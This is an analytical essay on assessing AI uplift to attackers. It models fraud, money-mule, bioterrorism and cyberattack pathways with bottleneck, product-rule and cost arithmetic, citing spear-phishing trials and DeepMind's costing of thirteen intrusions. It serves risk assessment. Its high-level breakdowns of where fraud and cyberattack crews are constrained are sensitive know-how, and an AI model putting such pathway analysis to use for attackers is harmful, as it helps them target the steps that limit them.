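# Shifting bottlenecks when AI makes one step of an attack easier

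## What a bottleneck is, and how relieving one exposes the next

A harm pathway is the sequence of steps an attacker must complete to cause a given harm, so an attacker who fails at any step fails altogether. A fraudster who wants a company's money has to choose employees to target, write each of them a convincing email, steal a password, get into an internal system, redirect a payment and launder the proceeds. *Attack Chain Analyses*, from the Golden Gate Institute, breaks down one common fraud in roughly this way. Network intrusions and biological attacks have pathways with different steps.

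At a given moment, one step usually limits how often, or how far, an attacker succeeds more than the other steps do. This step is called the bottleneck, or binding step. Relief is any change that makes a step easier, cheaper or faster for the attacker. AI can provide relief, and uplift is the improvement it gives an attacker over what the same attacker could do without it. That baseline matters a great deal, because a novice and an expert have different abilities without AI.

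A per-step assessment is a test or judgement of how much AI helps with one step, taken alone. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, ran one on emails that an attacker tailors to a single recipient. They divided 101 people into four groups and counted who clicked. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails from human experts, 54% for emails from a fully automated AI system, and 56% for emails from AI with a human in the loop. So an attacker who could manage only control-grade emails would gain a lot from AI, while an expert would gain almost no clicks and save only labour. The groups were small, averaging about 25 people. The figures also cover only one step near the start of a fraud, so they don't show how many more frauds a crew could finish. Only a whole-pathway test, in which people or AI systems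 must complete the full sequence, measures that directly.

Carter Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (CSIS, 2026) calls a capability dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm. By that definition, a large gain at one step may matter a great deal or not at all, depending on whether that step was a constraint. Factory managers have a well-developed way of thinking about this.

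### Goldratt's theory of constraints

In the late 1970s a neighbour who ran a plant making chicken coops asked the physicist Eliyahu Goldratt for help with scheduling. Goldratt wrote a program, then sold a version of it to large manufacturers, some of which ran into trouble. According to *The evolution of a management philosophy* (Watson, Blackstone and Gardiner, 2007), the schedules left some workstations idle at times, but the plants judged workers by how busy they were, so workers ignored the schedule and made parts that nobody could use yet. Goldratt and Jeff Cox wrote *The Goal* (1984), a novel about a manager trying to save his plant, largely to educate the workers.

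The theory of constraints starts from the claim that every system has at least one constraint, which is anything that limits how well the system meets its goal. A plant can ship only as much as its slowest necessary station can process, and running the other stations at full capacity only builds up stock in front of the slow one. One of the rules that Goldratt and a co-author published in 1986 is that "An hour saved at a non-bottleneck is just a mirage." The novel *The Goal*, as summarised by LitCharts, also illustrates the idea with a troop of boys hiking in single file, where a slow walker called Herbie, in the middle of the line, holds up everyone behind him.

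Goldratt turned the idea into a procedure, the five focusing steps. They were only implicit in the earliest versions of the novel, according to *The Process Of Change*, in A Guide to Implementing the Theory of Constraints, and he spelled them out in later editions:

1. Identify the constraint.
2. Exploit it, which means getting as much as possible out of it with the resources at hand.
3. Subordinate everything else to it, so that the other stations do only as much work as the constraint can use.
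4. Elevate it by adding capacity there.
5. If the constraint has broken, go back to step 1, and do not let inertia become the new constraint.

The fifth step matters most for judging risk. Once a plant has enough capacity at its old constraint, output rises until it meets some other limit. Pretorius notes in *Introducing in-between decision points to TOC's five focusing steps* that the next constraint will be less restrictive than the old one but will still limit output. He also records a disagreement about "inertia". Some writers take it to mean complacency, a failure to look for the next constraint, while Goldratt meant the old rules that people keep following after the reason for them has gone. People who assess attacks can make both mistakes. They may learn that a step has become easy and not look for the next constraint, or they may keep watching that step after the difficulty has moved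 elsewhere.

Critics say the theory is not new and can lead managers to overemphasise some problems and neglect others. Whether it is new matters little here, because the part that applies to attacks is simple arithmetic.

### A payment-fraud crew

Take an invented crew that tricks people into making payments. In a week it can research 400 targets, write 50 messages, hold 80 conversations and move 60 payments. Each figure is the number of frauds that the step could serve if nothing else held the crew back, and every fraud needs all four steps. (Steps can combine in other ways, for instance when each succeeds only some of the time.) The crew's throughput, the number of frauds it can complete in a given time, is then the smallest of the four capacities:

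throughput = min(400, 50, 80, 60) = 50 frauds a week

Writing messages is the bottleneck. Now the crew gets an AI system that raises its output a hundredfold, from 50 messages a week to 5,000. Throughput becomes min(400, 5,000, 80, 60) = 60, so the crew completes ten more frauds a week, a rise of 20%, and moving money becomes the bottleneck. Raising output to just 60 messages would have had the same effect.

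The ceiling for a step is the most that relieving it alone could add to throughput. It equals the smallest capacity among the other steps minus the present throughput, so it can be calculated before anyone builds the tool. For messages, the ceiling is min(400, 80, 60) − 50 = 10 frauds a week. For any other step, the smallest remaining capacity is the 50 messages, so the ceiling is 50 − 50 = 0.

Suppose the crew then lets AI hold its conversations as well and can manage 1,000 a week. Throughput stays at 60. What happens when it finds a way to move 300 payments depends on what it has done already:

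| What has changed | Research | Messages | Conversations | Payments | Frauds a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 400 | 50 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| Messages | 400 | 5,000 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| Messages and conversations | 400 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Payments only | 400 | 50 | 80 | 300 | 50 |
| Messages and payments | 400 | 5,000 | 80 | 300 | 80 |
| Messages, conversations and payments | 400 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 300 |

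The same improvement in moving money adds no frauds for a crew that still writes and talks by hand, 20 a week for a crew with AI-written messages, and 240 a week for a crew that has automated both messages and conversations. An assessor who tested improvements to messages, conversations and moving money one at a time on the original crew would find ten extra frauds a week from messages and none from the other two, although all three together add 250. A null result at one step therefore applies only to the crew as tested, and may no longer hold once another step improves. Even the last crew is close to another limit, because research caps output at 400 frauds a week.

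### Stolen passwords and money mules

Real attackers' weekly capacities are not public, but password theft, the visible step in online banking fraud, was probably not the bottleneck. Around 2010 the security industry put great effort into stopping it. Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley, two researchers at Microsoft, made a good case that thieves already had more passwords than they could use, first in *Phishing and Money Mules* (2010) and then at greater length in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* (2011).

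Their argument starts with an American rule, Regulation E, which caps a customer's liability for unauthorised electronic transfers at $50 if the customer reports the loss promptly. Most banks go further and refund everything. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and untraceably, any dishonest customer could move her savings to another account of her own, report a theft and collect a refund. To prevent this, banks have to be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password, so a thief who has only the password cannot keep the money.

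The thief therefore recruits a money mule, usually someone who believes the work is a real job. In the paper's example, the thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to the mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires $8,100 onwards through a service that cannot reverse the transfer. When the victim complains, the bank refunds the victim and reverses the payment into the mule's account. The victim loses nothing, the thief gains $8,100 and the mule loses $8,100.

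Every such theft uses up mules, and mules are scarce. Researchers who observed a single network of infected computers counted 8,310 stolen banking passwords in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. The journalist Brian Krebs, who says he has interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most get only one transfer. At that rate, emptying the accounts from that one network would take some 300,000 mules a year. Florêncio and Herley also cite a Cisco report that put the ratio of stolen credentials to mule capacity as high as 10,000 to 1. They argue in the earlier paper that a small cut in the number of compromised accounts would not reduce fraud at all, because fraud would fall only once accounts became scarce enough to be the bottleneck. By the same logic, a tool that doubled the supply of passwords would have left the number of thefts about the same.

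The claim that passwords were not the bottleneck is firmer than the claim about what was, for which the paper names two good candidates, the recruitment of mules and the banks' own fraud detection. For the crew above the difference hardly matters, because both sit at the step of moving money. Another of the paper's arguments is weaker than it looks. Stolen credentials were on offer for 5% of the account's balance or less, and the paper argues that nobody who could empty the account himself would sell so cheaply. But these were asking prices, not observed sales, and the same two researchers had earlier given a different explanation, that cheating was so common on these markets that it depressed every price. The wording also softened between versions. The 2011 abstract uses "demonstrate" for the claim that thieves pillage the mules' accounts and not the victims', while in the abstract of the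 version published in 2012 the argument only "suggests" it. The analysis covers only the bank accounts of US consumers, and the paper does not claim that it holds elsewhere.

*LLMs and Phishing* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2023) identifies the labour of persuading victims as the bottleneck in long-running scams. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) has evidence that points the same way, from interviews with 145 insiders of romance-baiting operations, in which scammers build an online relationship over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff did nothing but make first contact and build trust. Since the victims send the money themselves, the refund rule that defeats a password thief is presumably less of an obstacle. AI that can hold a conversation would then relieve the bottleneck,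 at least at first. But the number of staff doing this work only hints that it is the bottleneck. How much output would rise depends on how many more victims the senior staff who extract and launder the money could handle.

### Where the factory analogy fits poorly

Unlike a factory with one owner, one set of machines and one goal, fraud involves many crews with different bottlenecks, so AI that writes messages may help one crew a good deal and another not at all. Florêncio and Herley point out that new thieves keep arriving for as long as the business pays, that they quickly copy any successful innovation, and that the average return falls as more of them share the same pool of money. Crews can also share a bottleneck. If they all recruit from the same few thousand willing mules, an extra payment for one crew may be a lost payment for another, and adding up their separate gains would overstate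 the total.

Attackers also choose their targets, which bears on Goldratt's mirage. Unlike surplus parts in a factory, which are just clutter, surplus victims give a crew more targets to choose from. Florêncio and Herley expect thieves with few mules and many passwords to empty only the most promising accounts. Attackers choose among institutions too. In 2007 PayPal, with $12 billion in transactions, was the target of 40% of phishing sites, while the four largest US financial firms by assets, which held trillions, together drew less than 1% of attacks. Florêncio and Herley attribute the difference to money being much easier to get out of PayPal.

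The fraud crew still completes 60 frauds a week, but sending 5,000 messages lets it pick the 60 richest people who reply. If the average take rose from $2,000 to $5,000 (invented figures), weekly losses would rise from $120,000 to $300,000 even though the number of frauds stayed the same. A count of completed attacks would not show this increase, so the definition of a binding step covers how far attackers succeed as well as how often.

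Finally, unlike machines, banks, police and potential victims fight back. The Golden Gate Institute calls a response that grows with the volume of attacks a thermostatic effect. Its analysts also allow for several rate-limiting steps at once, because they think of a limit as a step that gets steadily harder the more attackers do it, whereas the crew's limits are fixed numbers. They expect an advance in AI to raise the rate of attacks significantly only if it helps with all of the rate-limiting steps, there is no important thermostatic effect, and defenders gain less from the same advance.

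## Deciding how the steps of a pathway combine

The fraud crew's throughput was the smallest of its four weekly capacities, so at first a better tool for anything except writing messages added no frauds. Uplift at a step that isn't the bottleneck has no effect on a rate, such as frauds per week, as long as each step has a fixed capacity of its own. It can still raise the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because the steps' chances multiply, and any time or money it saves lowers the attack's total. These effects may be very small if the step was already easy, but an assessor can't say how small until she has decided which quantity she is estimating.

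### Rates

Economists call the crew's minimum rule a Leontief rule. It assumes that every attack needs every step and that spare capacity at one step is of no use at another. Expressed as a ratio, for comparison with the other rules, the crew's ceiling is 1.2 for messages and 1 (no gain) for every other step.

Demirer, Horton and colleagues make the same assumption about ordinary firms in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), where they model production as an ordered series of steps, all of which a firm must complete to get any output. The working time the firm pays for adds up across the steps, and the chance that an AI system gets through a run of steps unsupervised falls as the run gets longer. So output, cost and reliability each follow a different rule, both in a firm and in an attack.

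### The chance that one attempt succeeds

Now follow a single fraud attempt through the same four steps. Suppose that the crew finds a suitable employee 90% of the time, that she answers the message 10% of the time, that the conversation then ends in a payment 50% of the time, and that the money gets away before the bank stops it 20% of the time. These are invented conditional success probabilities, meaning that each is the chance of passing a step, given that all earlier steps were passed. The chance that the whole attempt works is their product:

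0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.009

If AI-written messages raise the second figure from 0.1 to 0.9, the overall probability also rises ninefold, to 0.081. Under this rule, improving any step by some factor raises the overall probability by the same factor, wherever the step sits. Doubling the chance of an answer has the same effect as doubling the chance of getting the money out. The steps differ only in how much they can still improve. Since no probability can exceed 1, the largest factor by which a step can improve is 1 divided by its present probability.

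| Step | Chance of passing | Ceiling | Whole attempt if this step became certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 0.9 | 1.1-fold | 0.010 |
| Messages | 0.1 | 10-fold | 0.090 |
| Conversations | 0.5 | 2-fold | 0.018 |
| Payments | 0.2 | 5-fold | 0.045 |

When every step of an attack must succeed, making one step easier raises the overall chance of success unless that step was already certain to succeed or another is certain to fail. For example, a better phishing email does not help an attempt that the bank always stops.

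*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) applies the product rule to cyberattacks and calls it an AND-gate, because an attack needs every phase to succeed. It then estimates the expected harm from a pathway as the number of attempts per year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The product rule gives only the chance of success. The number of attempts a group can make depends on rates and time, so an assessor who wants expected harm will usually need more than one rule.

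The conditional part of the definition is easy to get wrong. If half of a group of attackers are skilled and pass each of two steps 90% of the time, and the rest pass each step 10% of the time, then testing either step alone on a mixed sample gives a 50% success rate. Multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but the true rate of passing both steps is 41%, because most of the people who reach the second step are skilled. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge a weakness of this kind in their model, which uses phase probabilities that do not vary with the attacker's skill and leaves out correlation between stages.

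Making one step easier can also change who reaches the later steps. Of 100 suitable employees, 10 answer the crew's crude message and 5 of those pay. A better message gets 90 answers, but the 80 extra people may be warier. If only 20 of them pay, then 25 of the 90 do, and the chance of success at the conversation step falls from 50% to about 28%. The whole attempt then succeeds 4.5% of the time, a fivefold gain. The simple product, which keeps the conversation step at 50%, gives a ninefold gain. Assessing the message step alone would not reveal the drop at the conversation step.

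The rule is most useful for deciding which steps to examine. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024), a paper on deliberate biological threats, divides an attack into six steps and gives each a rough rating for the chance of success. The first three, from forming an intention to obtaining data, are rated high, the next two low, and the last medium. The paper concludes that AI's effect on the last three may matter more. This is because AI can barely raise the success rate of a step that most attackers would pass anyway. The ratings are illustrative, since the data needed to quantify them do not exist, and the paper leaves them to expert judgement.

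### Time and cost

Suppose instead that one person works through the four steps of an attack alone, and that they take 10, 60, 20 and 10 days. The times add up to 100 days. If AI cuts the 60-day step to one day, the attack takes 41 days, about 2.4 times as fast. Even if AI made that step instant, the other three would still take 40 days, so the attack could be at most 100 / 40 = 2.5 times as fast.

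Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Gene Amdahl's argument, from 1967, concerned programs that can run only partly in parallel, so that adding processors speeds up one portion and leaves the rest alone. With f for the relieved step's share of the original time, and s for the factor by which that step gets faster,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

and the ceiling is 1 / (1 − f). Here f is 0.6 and s is 60. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same formula to people working with AI agents, where the part that does not shrink is the work that needs fresh human thought. It also points to a well-known reply, Gustafson's law, which is that people with more computing power tend to take on more work in the same time instead of finishing the old work sooner. Amdahl's formula assumes a fixed job. An attacker who saves 59 days might spend them on a second target, or on doing the other steps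 more carefully, and then the 2.4 understates what the tool did for him.

Under the sum rule, speeding up any step saves time. For someone working alone, cutting the 20-day step to one day shortens the whole attack from 100 days to 81, which allows about 23% more attacks in the same time. The minimum rule applies when a separate person handles each step and starts on the next attack as soon as the last one has moved on. The group then finishes one attack every 60 days, or about six a year. Cutting the 60-day step to one day triples that rate, because the 20-day step then sets the pace, while cutting only the 20-day step adds nothing. The group gains more from the cut to the 60-day step than someone working alone would.

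When an attacker can retry a failed step, a low success probability adds time. If a step takes two days to try and works one time in ten, he needs ten tries on average, or 20 days. Raising the chance to 0.9 cuts that to about 2.2 days. Such a step belongs in the sum of the steps' times. If a failure ends the attack, because the bank freezes the account or the police arrive, the step belongs in the product of success probabilities. Most pathways probably contain both kinds, so an assessor has to ask at each step what happens to an attacker who fails.

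Using the tool can also take time. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* describes a machine-learning method in biological engineering that gave a nearly 29-fold improvement over a traditional one but took its developers more than a year to build. The paper suggests it is fairer to compare the method with the rounds of ordinary trial and error that could have been done in that year. Once a finished tool is public, later users avoid most of this delay, so the objection applies more to the first user than to them.

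Small improvements in AI may also have no effect for a reason unrelated to bottlenecks. In the model that Demirer and colleagues built, better AI smoothly lowers the cost of any fixed way of working. But firms choose among a limited number of ways of working, so they may keep the same one until AI reaches some threshold of quality, then reorganise abruptly. If attackers behave the same way, a test that finds little benefit from one AI model is weaker evidence about the next one than it seems.

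### One formula for the three rules

Economists have a formula that contains all three rules, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution function, or CES. With equal weight on each of n steps, it is

Y = [ (x1^ρ + x2^ρ + … + xn^ρ) / n ]^(1/ρ)

Here x1 to xn measure how well each step goes, Y is a kind of average of them, and ρ sets the kind of average. People usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − ρ), instead of ρ.

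- As ρ falls towards minus infinity, σ goes to 0 and Y becomes the smallest of the x's. This is the minimum rule.
- At ρ = −1, σ is 0.5. If each x is a speed (1 divided by the days that a step takes), Y is n divided by the total number of days. This is the sum rule, and any ratio of two Y's is exactly the speed-up in Amdahl's law.
- As ρ approaches 0, σ goes to 1 and Y becomes the nth root of the product of the x's. Raising it to the power n gives back the chance that one attempt succeeds.

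The parameter σ measures how far a surplus at one step can make up for a shortage at another. When σ is 0, a surplus doesn't help at all. When σ is between 0 and 1, it helps a little, and economists call the steps complements. When σ is above 1, an attack could go ahead with one step missing entirely, so these values don't fit a pathway in which every step is necessary.

Putting the crew's weekly capacities (400, 50, 80 and 60) into the formula shows how much the result depends on this number. The table gives the factor by which Y rises when either of two steps improves on its own.

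| σ | Messages, from 50 to 5,000 | Payments, from 60 to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.30 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 1.50 |

Only one entry, in the row for σ = 0, shows no gain. In every row with σ below 1, messages can contribute only a limited amount, however many the crew sends. At σ = 1 that limit disappears, and Y keeps growing for as long as the capacity does. The product rule's ceiling of 1 divided by the probability therefore exists only because a probability cannot go above 1, not because of the way the steps combine.

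The row for 0.5 also describes a crew with equal teams at the four steps, in which everyone can do every job. Members move to wherever work is piling up, and the crew completes about 77 frauds a week, compared with 50 for the rigid crew. AI-written messages raise output from 77 to about 126, because the people who used to write them can hold conversations or move money instead. Faster payments alone raise it from 77 to about 104, although they don't help the rigid crew. Real crews probably fall in between, because a person who writes messages can't always launder money.

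None of this gives the value of σ for an actual attack. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) assumes a value between 0 and 1 for the tasks that make up AI research, and Jones and Tonetti, in their work on automation and growth, also treat the tasks in an economy as complements. Both assumptions concern legitimate production, but they make a value below 1 a reasonable starting point for attacks too. An assessor who needs a specific number will have to justify it using what she knows about how the attackers work.

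Demirer and colleagues show that when each firm follows the minimum rule but firms differ in how they use AI, output for the whole economy can take the constant-elasticity form. Something similar should hold for crime, which is a reason not to insist on an elasticity of 0 even if every attacker follows the minimum rule. If messages are the bottleneck for three crews in ten, a message-writing tool does nothing for the other seven, yet the total number of frauds goes up.

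### Relative and absolute gains

A ninefold gain sounds alarming, and 0.9% to 8.1% sounds less so, though both describe the same improvement in messages. The absolute gain in the chance of success is the improvement at the step multiplied by the chances at all the other steps:

absolute gain = (new chance − old chance) × product of the other chances

For the fraud attempt, the chances of the other three steps multiply to 0.09, so better messages alone could not raise the overall chance of success above 9%. Raising the chance for the messages step from 0.1 to 0.9 always makes the overall chance nine times higher, but the size of the increase depends on the other steps. If those three steps each had a chance of 0.9, the overall chance would rise from 7% to 66%. If they each had a chance of 0.01, it would rise from one in ten million to nine in ten million.

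A large relative increase may still leave a tiny probability, and a tiny probability may still matter when the harm is very large. Righetti (2025) estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that one scenario's annual probability might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, which is about a sevenfold increase but less than one percentage point. Calculating expected harm requires the absolute figure. The ratio is useful mainly when nobody knows the baseline, because under the product rule it does not depend on how hard the other steps are, as long as making one step easier does not change their chances of success.

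The effect of the improvement also depends on the number of attempts. A crew that makes 1,000 attempts can expect 9 successes before the improvement and 81 after it, a ninefold gain. Someone who makes 100 independent attempts and needs only one to work has about a 60% chance of success at 0.9% per attempt. At 8.1% per attempt he is almost certain to succeed, but his chance has less than doubled. Someone with a single attempt goes from a 0.9% chance to an 8.1% chance, so he is still unlikely to succeed.

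### Alternative routes

So far each step has had one way through. Attackers often have several, and each of them is a route. For the initial break-in of a cyberattack, Anterola and colleagues combine two, deceiving an employee or exploiting a software flaw, in what they call an OR-gate, since either will do. If the routes succeed independently with chances a and b, the attacker gets through with chance

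1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If a step has two independent routes that succeed with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.05, attackers pass it 14.5% of the time. If AI raises the weaker route's probability to 0.5, they pass it 55% of the time, nearly four times as often. Doubling the stronger route's probability instead, from 0.1 to 0.2, would raise the overall rate to only 24%.

An assessor who studies past attacks will mostly see the stronger route, because that is the one attackers used. She may correctly find that AI adds little to that route but miss that it has opened another. Romance scams, for example, get around the shortage of money mules because the victim sends the money herself. AI that holds the conversation with the victim makes that shortage matter less without reducing it.

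The formula assumes that the attacker can try both routes and that the routes fail independently. An alert security team might defeat both at once, which would make the combined chance closer to the better route's 10% than to 14.5%. The attacker may also get only one try, because a failed attempt puts the target on guard. He then picks the better route, and improving the other doesn't help him until it becomes the better one. Raising the weaker route's chance from 5% to 9% would leave his overall chance at 10%, but raising it to 50% would make it 50%. So a tool may improve several times with no effect on attacks, and then a further improvement may have a large effect, even if the steps before and after stay the same.

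Having several routes through a step also favours the attacker over the defender. The attacker must complete every step of the pathway but needs only one route through each, so a defender who wants to block a step has to guard every route through it. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes a related argument about whole economies. He thinks weak links slow the benefits of AI, because faster growth requires automating the vast majority of them, but may speed up the risks, because damaging a single link can do great harm.

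### One hard step or many

Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much an AI tool must help with an attack before it matters. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a family of AI models that design proteins, the smallest of which is free to download. They divide a biological attack into seven steps and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they call this judgement subjective. They use it to argue that EU law should require providers of such models to assess and reduce the risk of misuse.

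Qureshi and colleagues contrast their view with an earlier paper by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which they say holds that a biological tool must "unilaterally affect the chain" to add meaningfully to real-world risk. This overstates the paper's position. Peppin and colleagues call for studies of how AI interacts with each stage of an attack, including access to materials, skills and laboratories, instead of tests of a model's biological knowledge alone. They argue that even if language models make information easier to get, an attack may remain unlikely because of everything else an attacker needs. They come closest to the stronger claim when they say that language models are unlikely to present a risk if they lack specialised biological data or capabilities and cannot interact with other stages. That is a judgement about evidence from 2024 and about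 a different kind of model from ESM3.

Separating relative from absolute gains resolves much of the disagreement. Under the product rule, Peppin and colleagues are right that the overall chance of success can stay very low after one step gets easier. Qureshi and colleagues are also right that the chance still rises, and rises more if the tool eases several steps. The remaining dispute is over how hard the untouched steps are, which a list of the steps a tool could ease can't settle.

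Qureshi and colleagues cite a mathematical model from Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) as proof that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain. The model also implies that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on attackers. It therefore supports the case about ESM3 only if the hardest step is among the four, or if no step is much harder than the rest.

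Montague, by contrast, argues in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology* (2023) that one step is massively more difficult than all the others. His argument is theoretical because empirical data are lacking. Many of the biology and biosecurity experts Righetti interviewed for his report disagreed with the idea of a single barrier. They told him that no one technical step would block every attempt, and that removing any one would not guarantee success. Many compared the barriers to stacked slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so that few attempts get through them all. Interviews are weak evidence about how easily attempts get past each barrier, and Righetti labels the evidence on two of his three hard steps as limited.

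An example with invented numbers shows why it matters how the steps combine. Two three-step pathways each give an attempt a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The chances for the individual steps are 1, 1 and 0.001 on the first pathway, and 0.1 each on the second.

| What AI makes certain | One hard step (1, 1, 0.001) | Three layers (0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| The first step | 0.001 | 0.01 |
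| The first two steps | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| The third step only | 1 | 0.01 |

If only one of the three steps is hard, an assessor can watch that step closely and ignore the other two. If the steps act as layers, making any one of them easier raises the risk tenfold. No single test then looks decisive, and a tool that helps with two of the three steps is far more dangerous than a test of either step alone would suggest. The whole-chain analysis that Peppin and colleagues ask for makes sense in both cases, because an assessor has to look at the whole chain to find out which case applies.

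Company thresholds already reflect different assumptions, to some extent, about how the steps of a pathway combine. Under OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, as reproduced by Anterola and colleagues, a model meets the "High" cyber threshold if it removes bottlenecks to scaling operations, either by automating the operations from end to end or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities, so help with only part of a pathway can be enough. Google DeepMind's threshold requires enough uplift to add expected harm at severe scale, so the rest of the pathway has to allow the harm to happen. Anterola and colleagues point out that one model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

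Montague and Righetti's experts may not contradict each other, because they have different pathways in mind. Montague is concerned with agents that are new to the defenders and could have global consequences, whereas Righetti asks about individuals and very small groups causing an epidemic, largely by reproducing what others already know how to do. A step that is the main obstacle on one pathway may be a minor one on the other.

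The number of hard steps also depends on how the analyst divides the pathway. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* uses six steps where Qureshi and colleagues use seven, though both build on the work of Sandberg and Nelson. Merging two steps with chances of success of 0.1 and 0.5 gives one step with a chance of 0.05. That chance can rise at most 20-fold, compared with 10-fold and 2-fold for the separate steps. The chance of the whole attack succeeding stays the same, but the pathway now appears to have one severe barrier instead of two moderate ones.

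## Finding the step that binds next, and for which attackers

However an assessor divides a pathway, she can work out which step will limit an attacker once AI has made another one easy. The procedure adapts Goldratt's focusing steps, with an attacker in place of the factory:

1. Fix the attacker: his skill, money, time, helpers and goal.
2. Estimate how hard each step is for him without AI.
3. Remove the step that AI relieves, by treating it as perfect.
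4. Rank the remaining steps by how much each one limits him.
5. Ask whether AI also relieves the step now at the top. If it does, remove that step too and rank again.

She stops at the first step that AI leaves about as hard as before. "Perfect" means unlimited capacity if she is estimating a rate, certain success if she is estimating the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and zero time if she is adding up days. No real tool is perfect, so her answer is an upper limit on how much the relief can help.

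For the fraud crew, with messages removed, payments come to the top of the ranking, then conversations, then research. A newcomer who works alone might have a different order (his figures are invented too):

| Step | Crew, per week | Newcomer, per week |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 400 | 30 |
| Messages | 50 | 10 |
| Conversations | 80 | 8 |
| Payments | 60 | 1 |

The newcomer completes one fraud a week because he knows nobody who will move a second payment for him. The message-writing tool that brought the crew ten more frauds a week brings him none. If he found a better way to move money, his next limit would be conversations, at eight a week, and AI-written messages would still add nothing. An assessor who applied the crew's ranking to him would be wrong about both his current and next limits.

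### Keeping the attacker and the steps fixed

Some published methods try to tie each capability to a particular attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) pairs what an AI system can do with a "threat source", meaning who might misuse it, and an "environment", meaning the conditions of misuse. But its section on biological risk lists kinds of project as threat sources, such as speeding up the development of a new agent, rather than people with a given level of skill. The section also describes technical execution as often the main barrier in the build phase. That may well be true for a beginner but not for a professional, so anyone using the claim in a ranking first needs to specify the attacker.

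An assessor also needs to know how hard each step is without AI. Once attackers use AI routinely, records of recent attacks already reflect its help, so if she estimates difficulty from those records and then adjusts for AI, she will count some of that help twice. She needs older records, or evidence from people who do the work without AI.

The list of steps may also change. In *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI*, Matthew Walsh assumed that a biological attack has the same steps with or without AI. His reason in June 2024 was that AI tools could not yet reliably replace a step or remove the need for a later one. An assessor has to recheck that each time she ranks the steps, because the tools may have improved. If a crew gets around the shortage of money mules by turning to romance scams, for example, a ranking that kept the old payment step would wrongly put it first.

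Anterola and colleagues make a ranking of this kind for biological attacks, which they divide into five stages. AI already gives a large uplift on information, and models score too near the top of the tests for the tests to tell them apart. Uplift on design is substantial but still growing. In the other three stages, the barriers are physical work and tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice. Anterola and colleagues find that uplift across the whole chain is low, uncertain and uneven from one model to the next. They conclude that large gains in information may not affect the real risk much unless the later stages get easier too.

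Their "may not" is appropriately cautious. The hardest stage caps the overall chance of success, but better information could still raise that chance by a large factor, up to the cap, for someone who used to fail at the information stage. It would do little for a trained specialist who never failed there.

### What thirteen famous intrusions would cost to repeat

Google DeepMind has applied a ranking of this kind to cyberattacks, with far more data. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) collect representative attacks, find the bottlenecks in each, choose tests aimed at those bottlenecks, and use the results to judge how far a model could cut an attacker's costs.

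To build the collection, they drew on databases of past incidents and more than 12,000 recorded attempts, from over 20 countries, to use AI in cyberattacks. They chose seven types of attack, including phishing, malicious software and denial of service (flooding a system until it stops working), preferring types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. The 12,000 records show where attackers have tried AI, which may be where it was easiest to use rather than where they were stuck. So to find the bottlenecks, the team used a survey and a set of detailed timelines of real intrusions from Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm.

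In the survey, ten Google specialists in attacking computer systems estimated what it would take to repeat thirteen very damaging attacks from 2010 to 2023, among them Stuxnet, WannaCry and the SolarWinds espionage campaign. The team assumed the attacker was a security expert of median skill at Google, working without AI. Each specialist took two attacks and gave ranges for the days of work and the money that every phase would need. Seven attacks had two estimates and six had one, which a second specialist reviewed. The team converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

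| Phase | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the tools) | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives (stealing or damaging) | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

The seven averages probably cover all thirteen attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues describe them as covering only the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck, but four of them are below the 10% that defines a bottleneck, and together they add up to about 100%.

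Costs add up, so the sum rule applies, and the procedure can continue from where the team left off. If AI made weaponization free, the average attack would cost 36% less, a reduction by a factor of about 1.6. Reconnaissance would then account for 30% of the remaining cost, actions on objectives for 27%, exploitation for 15% and delivery for 13%. Exploitation and delivery would now pass the 10% line on average, although neither had become harder. If AI made reconnaissance free as well, the total reduction would be a factor of about 2.2, and actions on objectives would be the largest remaining cost.

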